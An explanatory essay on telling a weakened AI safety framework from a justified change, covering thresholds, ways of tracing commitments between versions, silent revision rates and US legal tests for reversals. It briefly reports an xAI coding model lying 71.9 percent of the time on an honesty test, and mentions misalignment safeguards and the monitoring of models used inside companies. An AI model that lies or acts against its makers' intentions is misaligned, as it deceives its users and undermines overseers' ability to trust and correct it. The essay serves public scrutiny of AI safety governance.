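# How to tell a weakened AI safety commitment from a justified reassessment of risk

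## Safety frameworks and what can change in them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company describes how it tests its most capable models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm is severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own framework that December. More companies followed after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where AI developers promised to publish such documents. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve companies that have done so. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most of this risk management as voluntary, though California and the European Union now set legal requirements for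 these documents and for revising them.

Companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Every framework consists of commitments, which are statements that bind the company to a practice at any strength from "must" to "may". Most of the changes that Zhu traced weaken a commitment. A reader who sees such a change wants to know whether the company has learned something about the risk or has dropped a promise that became inconvenient.

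### From risk category to consequence

A safety framework links a risk to a test, a threshold and a required response. For example, an invented company, Halden, has a framework that covers one risk category, the danger that a model might help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Halden's staff test each new model before release with an exam of laboratory troubleshooting questions. The capability threshold is a score of 60 percent, about what a trained technician would get. If a model reaches that score, Halden will not release it until a safeguard is in place, in this case a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions from every user. This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model until the required safeguards exist.

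In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), working for the research group SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They put an "if-then" pairing at the core of a good framework: if a measure of risk reaches a set level, the protections must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, the company stops until they do. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so removing one weakens those that follow.

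OpenAI's safety framework focuses on three categories of risk, called Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and human experts investigate results that need checking. Each category has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, so safeguards must be in place during development. If OpenAI has not yet worked out what safeguards would be adequate, it must "halt further development".

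In August 2026, after testing an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks, the upper threshold. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September that Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level. The classification led to stronger safeguards.

All of this depends on test scores, which are only a proxy for the danger. Halden is worried about what a person could do in a makeshift laboratory, but it measures performance on an exam. The figure of 60 could be too high or too low, and Halden may not find out which until after publishing it.

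### Who writes the rules, and why they need revising

A company writes its own safety framework, applies it to its own models and revises it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of an internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and may do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same procedure, with a review at least once a year. So the executive who decides whether to release a model also decides whether to move the threshold that could block its release. Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2025 policy gave release decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, and required board approval for policy changes. They found no role for internal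 audit in seven of the twelve frameworks.

Although this arrangement invites suspicion, forbidding all revision would be worse. The early frameworks were guesses, and the companies knew it. OpenAI (2023) called its thresholds "speculative" and its list of risk categories almost certainly incomplete. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework OpenAI began rewriting this August dated back to 2023, and that models were by then approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. A ban on revision would have kept the oldest guesses in place just as they started to matter. It would also have blocked improvements, such as the threshold Anthropic added in 2025 for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty the "evidence dilemma": acting early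 may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Some early rules also turned out to be hard to follow well. Anthropic originally allowed three months between rounds of testing. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round three days late, that the extra days had produced better tests, and that it was lengthening the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The new rule is less strict, but the reason for it is decent, since a hurried test can miss abilities that a careful one would reveal. However, Anthropic relaxed the rule after breaking it, as a company with a much worse reason would also have done.

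### Four kinds of loosening

Halden could loosen its framework by changing any part of it. It could drop the risk category, deleting biology from the document along with the exam, the threshold of 60, the filter and the promise. It could raise the threshold to 80, so that a model scoring 70, which needed the filter under the old text, could be released without it. It could narrow the safeguard by keeping the threshold at 60 but applying the filter only to free accounts, not to business customers. Or it could remove the consequence by changing "will not release" to "will consider delaying release". Halden would then still test the model, and perhaps still build the filter, but it could release the model whatever the score.

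Each of these changes is a weakening, meaning that it makes a commitment less binding, but some are easier to spot than others. A missing category is visible in the table of contents. Halden can raise a threshold without changing the number, by keeping the 60 and writing harder questions, or it can replace the threshold with a phrase such as "expert-level ability" that it interprets for itself. Changing one verb can remove a consequence. Often there is little to remove, because most companies, as Stelling and colleagues found, already hedge their pause commitments with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

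A threshold that no model could reach has the same effect as dropping the category, even if the heading remains. A category removed from one document may also remain in another. OpenAI now has two frameworks, the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It wrote the second to meet Californian and European legal requirements, and the two list different risks. Anyone who finds a category missing from one should check the other before concluding that OpenAI has stopped tracking that risk.

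### Weakening, justification and motive

Suppose Halden has raised its threshold from 60 to 80. When people debate a change like this in public, they tend to treat three questions as one, though each needs different evidence.

A reader can tell whether the new text binds less just by comparing the two versions, without knowing any biology. It does bind less, because models scoring from 60 to 79 used to need the filter and no longer do.

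Halden's change is a justified reassessment if evidence or argument about the risk, available when Halden made the change, supports it, whatever Halden's motive. For example, the change would be justified if Halden had already run a study in which people with help from a model scoring 70 did no better at laboratory work than people with a search engine. A study that appears a year later may show that Halden was lucky, but it cannot justify the earlier decision.

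A company might change its safety framework because of a rival's launch, a worried investor, or a staff scientist who had disliked the old test for months. Any of these can be the cause whether or not the evidence for the change was good.

| Halden raises its threshold from 60 to 80 | A rival's launch prompted the change | No rival's launch played a part |
|---|---|---|
| **The evidence at the time supported 80** | Halden's new model scores 70 and a rival has just released a similar one. Halden pays for a study in the hope of a higher threshold, and the study, a sound one, supports 80. | Staff scientists run the same study as routine work, with no release in sight, and propose 80. |
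| **The evidence at the time did not support 80** | The same model scores 70 a week before its launch. Halden changes the number and has no study. | Staff sincerely believe that 60 was overcautious and change it without checking. |

All four cells contain the same weakening, word for word. It is justified in the top row, even where Halden acted for commercial reasons, and unjustified in the bottom row, even where everyone meant well. Proof that competition drove the change may reflect badly on the company, but neither that nor proof of good faith shows whether 80 is the right number.

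Pressure still matters, because a company that wants a higher threshold will search harder for studies in its favour and may stop searching once it has one. Knowing about the pressure is a reason to read the study more closely, or to give it less weight if no outsider can read it, but the pressure doesn't make the study false.

### What an outsider can see

Outsiders can compare the text before and after a revision, and they know when the revision appeared and when the company and its rivals released their next models. They seldom have the evidence the company acted on. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a full account of which biology questions a model answers well would help people who want to cause harm. Some of it is commercial, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its published results for either reason. Independent testers could fill part of the gap, but Stelling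 and colleagues found no framework in which a company commits to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. An outsider can therefore usually tell that Halden's change belongs in the table, but often has to guess which cell it belongs in.

What a company publishes can also change while its practice stays the same. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, even where its policy does not require a pause. By its own account, it was already free to do so. Similarly, Halden could delete the filter from its framework and keep running the filter.

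A company can also change its practice without changing the text of its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the August announcement that followed the first Astra findings, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run of that kind and extended its monitoring, which used computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored. It took these steps before it had finished revising the framework. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, but Astra reached it while the revision was under way.

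Companies also fall short of their own safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests. Anthropic admitted after the first year of its policy that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Someone who read only the frameworks would have given both companies too much credit, and would have given OpenAI too little in August 2026.

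A weakening is a change in a published text, and it does not prove that the company has become less careful. The text still matters because it is what outsiders can hold the company to. In its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described its current precautions, including isolated test environments during research and close monitoring of models that its own staff use. If a precaution appears only in a post like that, the company can drop it without revising its framework, and outsiders will not have two versions to compare.

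## Finding every change between two versions

A company that revises its safety framework usually publishes a revision account, which may be a changelog, a blog post or a redline (a marked-up text showing every word added or deleted). Companies leave a good deal out of these accounts, so it is safer to compare the two texts before reading the account. Zhu has set out a procedure for doing so. The work is slow and requires patience more than knowledge of AI.

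### Getting hold of both texts

The current version of a framework is easy to find, but the company may have taken down the old one. A good place to start is *Published company policies*, an index by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It has dated copies of many frameworks, including nine versions of Anthropic's. The Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, has many of the versions missing from the index. Zhu took fourteen files from there but still could not retrieve three versions known to have existed.

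Companies sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such cases. Most of the differences were trivial, such as Google DeepMind's correction of a contributor's surname, but Meta made two that mattered. Its February 2025 framework originally covered models that match or exceed the abilities of the leading ones. In a copy from late March with the same version number, Meta had removed the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only equalled the leading ones. Meta also reworded the condition under which it would refuse to release a model. Anyone who wants to hold a company to its text should save a copy on the day it is published.

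The reader also needs any companion documents that a company may have moved a commitment into, and should check their dates. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, so it could not have moved a commitment there when it removed that commitment from its main framework in April 2025. Anthropic's companion document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu could find only the latest version on the site that hosts them, so an outsider can read Anthropic's account of the changes but cannot check it.

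### Tracing each commitment

The reader lists every commitment in the older version. Under Zhu's rules, a sentence counts if its subject is the company, or a named part of it, and it states what that subject will do, may do or intends to do. Standing practices in the present tense also count, so "we test every model" is as much a commitment as "we will test every model". Definitions, descriptions of a danger and reports of past tests do not count. Anthropic's first policy contains 73 commitments by these rules.

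Next, the reader looks in the newer version for the passage that covers the same subject as each old commitment, even if the company has moved or reworded it. Software that highlights differences helps when a company has edited a document lightly, but it helps little when the company has rewritten most of the text, as OpenAI did in 2025, because the software will highlight nearly everything. Once the reader has matched each old commitment to a passage or noted that it has no match, they check the new version for commitments that the old one lacked.

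Each commitment then gets one of six labels. Suppose that Halden has published a second version of a slightly fuller framework.

| First version | Second version | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Halden will test each new model before release. | Halden tests each new model before release. | Retained |
| Halden will retest released models once a year. | Halden will retest released models every six months. | Strengthened |
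| An outside laboratory will check the exam results. | Halden's staff will check the exam results. | Weakened |
| Halden will publish each model's score. | No counterpart | Removed |
| Halden will store its models on an isolated network. | No counterpart, but the same sentence is now in Halden's security handbook | Relocated |
| No predecessor | Halden will consult two biologists before each release. | Added |

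Zhu applies six tests to separate real changes from rewording. A change is material if it alters the scope of a commitment, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, the strength of the obligation, how much the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Halden kept its check but moved it from an outside laboratory to its own staff, which changes who has to act.

A commitment's strength depends largely on its verb. "Must", "will" and "commit to" are strongest, followed by "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend". A change is material if it moves a commitment from one of these levels to another, so swapping "must" for "will" is not material. Removing an item from a list can also be material. If Halden promises to test for dangers "including" anthrax and smallpox, dropping smallpox is a material change, because the list defines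 what the promise covers. If Halden had written "for example" instead, the promise would stand without either disease.

When a company loosens one part of a commitment and tightens another, Zhu counts the change as a weakening and flags it as mixed. This rule slightly raises the share of weakenings, which make up 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments with the mixed cases included and 70 percent without them.

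Tracing leaves more room for judgement than these rules suggest. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models got ahead of its safety procedures. Zhu pairs this with a passage in version 2.0, where Anthropic promises to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" until the required safeguards are ready, and records a silent weakening. But version 2.2 of the same policy includes a promise to pause training if the company's security is not yet good enough for the model. At least part of the original pause commitment seems to have carried over into this promise too, and a coder who had paired the two might have described the change more mildly. A broad promise often splits into several narrow ones, so a reader should look for all of them before deciding that the promise has been dropped.

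### Checking the list against the company's account

The reader reads the company's own account of the changes only after finding them. For each material change, the reader asks whether someone who had read only that account would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Companies sometimes announce a large weakening openly. Meta stated in its 2026 changelog that its response to a model in the high-risk band had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft's 2026 changelog has an item about "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Microsoft had previously discussed improvements to its framework every six months, and the new version changed this to at least every twelve. A reader of the changelog learns that the interval changed but not that it doubled, so Zhu counts the change as partly announced. A change is silent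 if the company's account of its changes does not identify it at all.

The share of material changes that readers cannot properly identify from the account is the silent revision rate, and Zhu calculates it in two ways:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The strict rate is more useful for learning what happened to a particular commitment, while the lenient rate is enough for a reader who only wants to know where to look.

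### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contained 41 commitments by Zhu's count. Version 2, which replaced it in April 2025, made 42 material changes. Thirty weaken, remove or relocate a commitment, two strengthen one, and ten are additions. OpenAI explained the revision in a twelve-item changelog at the back of the new version and a blog post, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Zhu found that 18 of the changes were announced there, 14 were partly announced and 10 were unannounced. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 24 out of 42 (57 percent). The lenient rate, which counts only the fully unannounced changes, is 10 out of 42 (24 percent).

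Some of the announced changes are large. OpenAI stated in the changelog that it was giving less priority to safety drills, which it had planned to hold at least once a year, and that it would handle persuasion risk outside the framework.

Other changes are harder to find. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that its leadership would appoint the Safety Advisory Group in consultation with the board of directors. Version 2 leaves out the consultation. The last item in the changelog begins "Clarify the governance process" and describes the group's duties, but it doesn't mention appointments. Careful readers might disagree about whether this change was partly announced or made silently.

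OpenAI also committed in 2023 to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. Under version 2, it will work with outside evaluators if it decides a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog or the post. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) warned readers not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete. He regretted the loss of a section on "unknown unknowns", in which OpenAI had promised to keep searching for dangers not yet on its list. He describes the new approach as revising the framework once such a danger becomes known.

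One of the ten silent changes concerns models that OpenAI derives from a model it has already tested. OpenAI can distil a model (train a smaller one to imitate it), fine-tune it (train it further on specialised material) or quantise it (store its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run). In 2023 OpenAI planned to run its tests as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability. Under a footnote in version 2, models derived from one that did not reach the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that their abilities have increased significantly. None of the twelve changelog items covers this change.

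The footnote is reasonable for quantised models, which are copies of the original that are cheaper to run, and usually for distilled ones. It is harder to justify for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning is meant to make a model better at something. OpenAI might have no reason to believe that a fine-tuned model had become better at dangerous biology until it tested that model. Version 2 keeps part of the old protection, because the framework applies again if OpenAI starts letting customers fine-tune a model and the earlier safety reports no longer fit as a result.

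OpenAI also changed what it says about fine-tuning as a way of testing. In 2023 it promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", which meant training a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible in one respect and then measuring that copy. In version 2 OpenAI still plans to measure what a determined attacker could get from a model, using a version that seldom refuses. But it mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if it plans to release the model's weights, the numbers outsiders would need to train the model further. The relevant changelog item begins "Provide more detail on our capability elicitation approach", so a reader would be unlikely to expect a narrower promise.

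Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. He also said that he was happy overall to see the framework updated, and that OpenAI had not strictly been obliged to update it. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler argues more broadly that companies sometimes have internal versions specialised for one field and do not seem to test them, although these versions may well outperform the general model.

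Counting changes helps ensure that none are missed, but it cannot show whether a framework has become better or worse, because a dropped footnote counts as much as a new category of risk. The revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contained thirty weakenings and two strengthenings, yet AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, called the new version "clearly better" than the old one, while finding it underspecified and totally inadequate. The reviewer thought that OpenAI had worked out more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, and welcomed its new attention to the danger that a model used inside the company might act against OpenAI's intentions.

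### How much companies leave out

Zhu collected 43 framework versions from twelve companies, along with nine companion documents and every revision account Zhu could find. The versions form nineteen consecutive pairs, and Zhu traced twelve of these in full, covering 710 commitments. Companies had published accounts of the revisions for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which the accounts failed to identify 64 percent on the strict measure and 30 percent on the lenient one. The difference comes from the roughly one third of changes for which a company named the right area of the framework but did not say what had changed there.

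These rates depend on how much text counts as one change. If a single changed paragraph is counted as three commitments and the company describes it in one vague line, three changes are counted as unannounced instead of one. When Zhu grouped the changes by section and counted a whole section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

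Longer accounts were not much more informative. Anthropic's account of version 3.0, which dropped its unilateral pause commitment, is more than 14,000 words long and still has a strict rate of 67 percent. Google DeepMind's account of its latest revision is 358 words long and has the lowest rate of the eight, at 48 percent. Zhu suggests that the number of separate items matters more than the length, and the rates tend to fall as the number of items rises. But this finding is weak, because there are only eight revisions and the relationship nearly disappears when the number of items is measured relative to the number of changes to report.

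A redline is more complete, almost by definition. Zhu checked one redline in full, for Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that it marked all five material changes. On the strict measure, Anthropic's changelog and version history together left out two of the five. Readers of a redline still have to judge which changes matter, because it marks a corrected date the same way as a deleted promise.

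In January 2026 California began requiring large developers to publish a justification whenever they materially modify a framework, with no visible effect so far. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before that date and 67 percent for the five since, though that is too few revisions to judge the law by. Under the law, a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed, and Zhu would like the list to be required as well.

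### Whether weakenings are harder to see

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, including xAI's, 75 percent weaken, remove or relocate the commitment. That figure leaves out 173 additions. Including them would lower the share to a little under half of all material changes. But an addition is not always an improvement, because a sentence in which a company says that it "may" do something also counts as a commitment.

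Weakenings were also harder to identify from the companies' accounts. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, against 52 percent of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu takes two possible explanations from sociology. One is structural secrecy, a term from Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a large organisation nobody sees everything, so the people who write a changelog record the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest. That would explain why accounts are incomplete, but not why they omit weakenings more often. The other is decoupling, in which an organisation maintains a respectable formal structure for outsiders while its work follows other rules. Such an organisation would naturally describe what it had added and say less about what it had loosened.

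Zhu thinks the difference between 70 and 52 percent fits decoupling better, but allows that the people who write changelogs may just be keen on their new ideas. On the lenient measure, however, companies passed over 33 percent of weakenings entirely and nearly the same share of strengthenings, 30 percent. With weakenings, they more often named the subject without saying which way it had changed, as Microsoft did with its "cadence". This looks more like tact than oversight, since whoever wrote the line evidently knew that something had changed.

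This part of the evidence is also the least reliable. No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. A version of Anthropic's language model, Claude, helped with the first pass through all 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 found one error. The same model checked the results in further runs, and two other versions of Claude checked a sample of fifty. All of them used rules Zhu had written. The documents included Anthropic's own policy, which is a little awkward because Anthropic makes Claude.

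The models' labels matched Zhu's well on whether a change was material and whether it was a weakening, but much less well on how fully the company had announced it. In the sample of fifty, agreement on that last question fell below the level that researchers in this kind of work normally require even for tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced, and the difference in how fully companies announced weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction. Some comparisons within a single revision are also based on very few changes, such as OpenAI's, which includes only two strengthenings.

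Some of the totals are more reliable than others. When Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weaken them held up under every check. There is still no comparison with other industries, so nobody knows whether banks or drug manufacturers describe changes to their published policies any better than these companies do.

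### Scoring frameworks and watching companies

Other researchers grade each framework as it stands. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54 percent. These scores help show how little most frameworks commit a company to, and they help answer a company that calls a stronger promise impractical when a rival has already made it.

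A score is a poor measure of change. If Halden stopped publishing its results and began consulting biologists, its total might stay the same. Scores also go out of date, and Anthropic's 34 percent was for a policy it has since replaced. Stelling and colleagues looked at some revisions and concluded that certain commitments had weakened without clear justification. They also pointed out that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat without changelogs and stated reasons.

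The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to companies' safety policies, including unannounced ones, on its AI Policy Watchtower site. It also records apparent violations, which can reveal problems that comparing texts would miss. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the first model OpenAI had classed as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment, the danger of a model acting against its makers' intentions, when the company uses such a model widely internally. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant to apply only to models that can also act alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

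Adler and Mowshowitz both thought the wording was clear. OpenAI's requirement does not include the condition about long periods of independent action, but the description of the risk beside it mentions them, so the company's reading has some basis. Either way, OpenAI had narrowed the commitment in practice without changing its wording, so someone comparing versions would have marked it as retained.

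The Watchtower is also incomplete, because its staff can log only what they notice. They do not publish a count of all the changes in a revision, so readers cannot work out from it what share went unannounced. The Midas Project also campaigns for stricter rules, and Gallagher selects cases to support that argument. But the staff can respond within days, while a full tracing takes far longer, and their entries help show which revisions are worth tracing in full.

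### xAI's revisions

xAI has revised its framework four times and, as far as Zhu could discover, has never published an account of what it changed. Between the first draft in February 2025 and the version of June 2026 there were 88 material changes, 34 of them in August 2025 and 44 in the latest revision.

None of this affects the figures of 64 and 30 percent, because Zhu calculates a rate only for companies that have published an account. That excludes xAI, which disclosed the least. Counting all of xAI's changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent.

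For a company like this, tracing a commitment is the only way to find out what happened to it. For example, the August 2025 version of xAI's framework contained an unusually clear threshold. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is, if anything, more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks by itself. The threshold was still in the framework in December. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with a general statement that it applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk it has identified, and Zhu found no explanation from the company for removing the threshold.

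## What a stated reason has to contain

A reader who has found a weakening then looks for the company's reason for it. Sometimes the company only describes the change. Naver, a South Korean internet company, used to aim to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. When it dropped that rule in 2026, it announced that it was replacing "a single performance-based criterion" with separate criteria for context, use case and impact. Zhu counts the change as fully announced, but the announcement gives no reason for it.

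### Six kinds of reason

The reasons companies do give are mostly of six kinds, and each needs different evidence.

| Reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is smaller than the company thought | A sound study in which the model gave people no real help with the dangerous task | A better study that finds an effect, or actual misuse | Outside scientists if the company publishes its methods, otherwise government testers |
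| Another policy handles it | A matching commitment, in force on the day of the revision | No match, or a weaker one | Anyone with both documents |
| Nobody can measure it | Serious attempts by several groups, with contradictory results | A working test at a rival or a university | Researchers who design such tests |
| The safeguard does not work, or costs too much | Records of people getting past it, or figures for its cost | The company or a rival still uses it elsewhere | Outside testers for whether it works, an auditor for what it costs |
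| Rivals are not doing the same | Rivals' frameworks and releases | A rival that does the same or more | Anyone, but only for what rivals make public |
| The law now covers it | A legal duty, in force, at least as strict as the old commitment | A narrower law, or one that sets only a minimum | Anyone who reads the law |

A study that finds no danger is weak evidence of safety if it was unlikely to detect danger in the first place. If Halden gave its model to ten people and a search engine to ten others, the two groups could easily do equally well even if the model really helped. The stated reason also has to support the specific change the company made. If a company says today's models are too weak to be dangerous, that explains why no model has reached its threshold. It is a reason to leave the threshold where it is, since keeping it requires little beyond running the tests.

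A reader can easily check whether another policy handles a risk, but has to compare the wording as well as the subject. Anthropic's 2025 policy included plans for security audits, which the company expected to include independent validation of its risk assessments, a sampled audit of its controls and attacks by renowned experts. Version 3.0 left the plans out. The nearest match Zhu found is a passage in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes the security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed" but omits most of the detail. The only available copy of that document dates from July 2026, five months after the revision, so it cannot show what protection was in place when the policy was revised.

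Moving a protection can also change when it works. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI argues that many risks of harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, are best addressed by measures like monitoring after release rather than by testing the model beforehand. It gave a related reason in 2025 for moving persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. Monitoring can catch a campaign only after it has started, whereas a test could delay the release. OpenAI also says its approach to this risk is still at an early stage, which is a separate reason and needs separate evidence. Records of campaigns OpenAI had caught would support the claim about monitoring, while an account of the tests it had tried and found inadequate would support the claim that testing is immature.

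A company's failure to measure a danger is not evidence of how large the danger is, so the failure can justify a stricter rule as easily as a looser one. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. A company that responds to the same uncertainty by deleting a test needs a further argument for loosening its rules rather than tightening them.

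The complaint that a safeguard doesn't work is different from the complaint that its drawbacks are too great, though companies can easily confuse the two. If people can get past Halden's filter, its model is more dangerous than the framework assumed, and Halden needs a better filter. If the filter works but blocks vaccine researchers, Halden could publish the number of legitimate requests it refused, and the researchers could confirm that they had been blocked. Companies need to support claims about drawbacks with figures like this. In August, OpenAI gave a figure for the computing power its extended monitoring used, which outsiders can assess.

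Pointing to rivals, as Anthropic did for version 3.0 of its policy, doesn't show that the danger has shrunk. Rivals' behavior can also change within months. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that in September 2026, AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow their development together. If the companies did agree to this, none of them can easily argue that its rivals will never slow down. But if a court found the agreement illegal, a company would have a better excuse for not waiting for the others.

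A company that cites the law as its reason for a change should be able to show that the law required the change or replaces what the company removed. Microsoft gave "regulatory obligations" as its reason for changing how often it discusses improvements to its framework. California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) requires a review at least once a year. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires an assessment at least every twelve months, and sooner if a company has grounds to think its framework has become inadequate. Both set only a minimum frequency, so Microsoft could have kept its six-monthly discussions and complied with both.

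The California law is an even worse substitute for a threshold. It requires a company to describe its thresholds and comply with its own framework, but it lets the company choose the thresholds. If Halden deleted its figure of 60, arguing that California now regulated the risk, it would remove the rule that California could have held it to.

### How American courts test a reversal

US courts have long judged whether institutions had good reasons for reversing their decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets them set aside a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary, and the Supreme Court has explained in three well-known cases how this standard applies when an agency reverses itself.

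*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned a 1977 rule that new cars must have either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. The road safety agency withdrew the rule in 1981, before it took effect, because carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of their cars, most of the belts would be easy to detach, and the agency doubted that people would leave them attached. The Supreme Court found the withdrawal arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone, since its doubts were only about belts. Five of them also held that it could not simply point to uncertainty about the belts and had to explain why the evidence led it to withdraw the rule. An agency has to examine the relevant data and connect the facts it finds with its choice, and a court will not supply a reason that the agency did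 not give.

The Court was more lenient in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission had generally tolerated isolated swear words on television, but in 2004 it decided that a single one could count as indecent. Fox challenged the change and lost on this point by five votes to four. The Court held that an agency does not have to prove its new policy is better than the old one, as long as it has good reasons for the new policy and believes it is better. But the agency has to show that it knows it is changing its policy. It must also give a fuller explanation if the new policy rests on findings of fact that contradict its earlier ones, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

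This seems a fair standard for safety frameworks, because their early thresholds were guesses. Halden should not have to prove that 60 was a mistake before choosing another number. But suppose Halden wrote in its first framework that a model scoring 60 was about as capable as a trained technician, and now describes such a model as harmless. It would be contradicting its own finding, and would need to explain what it has learned since.

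In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court looked at whether the stated reason was the real one. The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to ask for it, first trying two offices that do not enforce that Act. The Court held that the evidence before Ross could support his decision, but it sent the decision back to him because the only reason he had given appeared to be "contrived".

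A contrived reason does not make a change unjustified, and neither does a commercial motive. But if Halden falsely claimed that its scientists had asked for the threshold of 80, it would lose the benefit of the doubt. An outsider who cannot read Halden's study has to rely on Halden's description of it, and would trust that description much less after learning that Halden had given a false account of how it made the decision.

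These cases suggest several questions to ask about a framework revision:

- Does the company acknowledge that this commitment has changed, and in which direction?
- What facts does it give, and do they support this change or only a smaller one?
- If it relies on uncertainty, does it explain why uncertainty favours the looser rule?
- Does the new version contradict something the company used to present as fact, and if so, what has it learned since?
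- Has anyone relied on the old commitment, such as an employee who joined the company because of it?
- Does the reason fit the order of events and what executives said before the revision?

The comparison with agencies has limits. The 1946 Act does not apply to companies, so no court can use it to restore Halden's old threshold on the grounds that the explanation for the new one was poor. Congress tells agencies what they may consider, whereas Halden may consider its profits. An agency must also keep a record of the material behind its decision, though in the census case much of the damaging evidence emerged only after a judge ordered the government to hand over more. Halden keeps no public record, so outsiders can seldom answer the last question on the list, the question that decided the census case.

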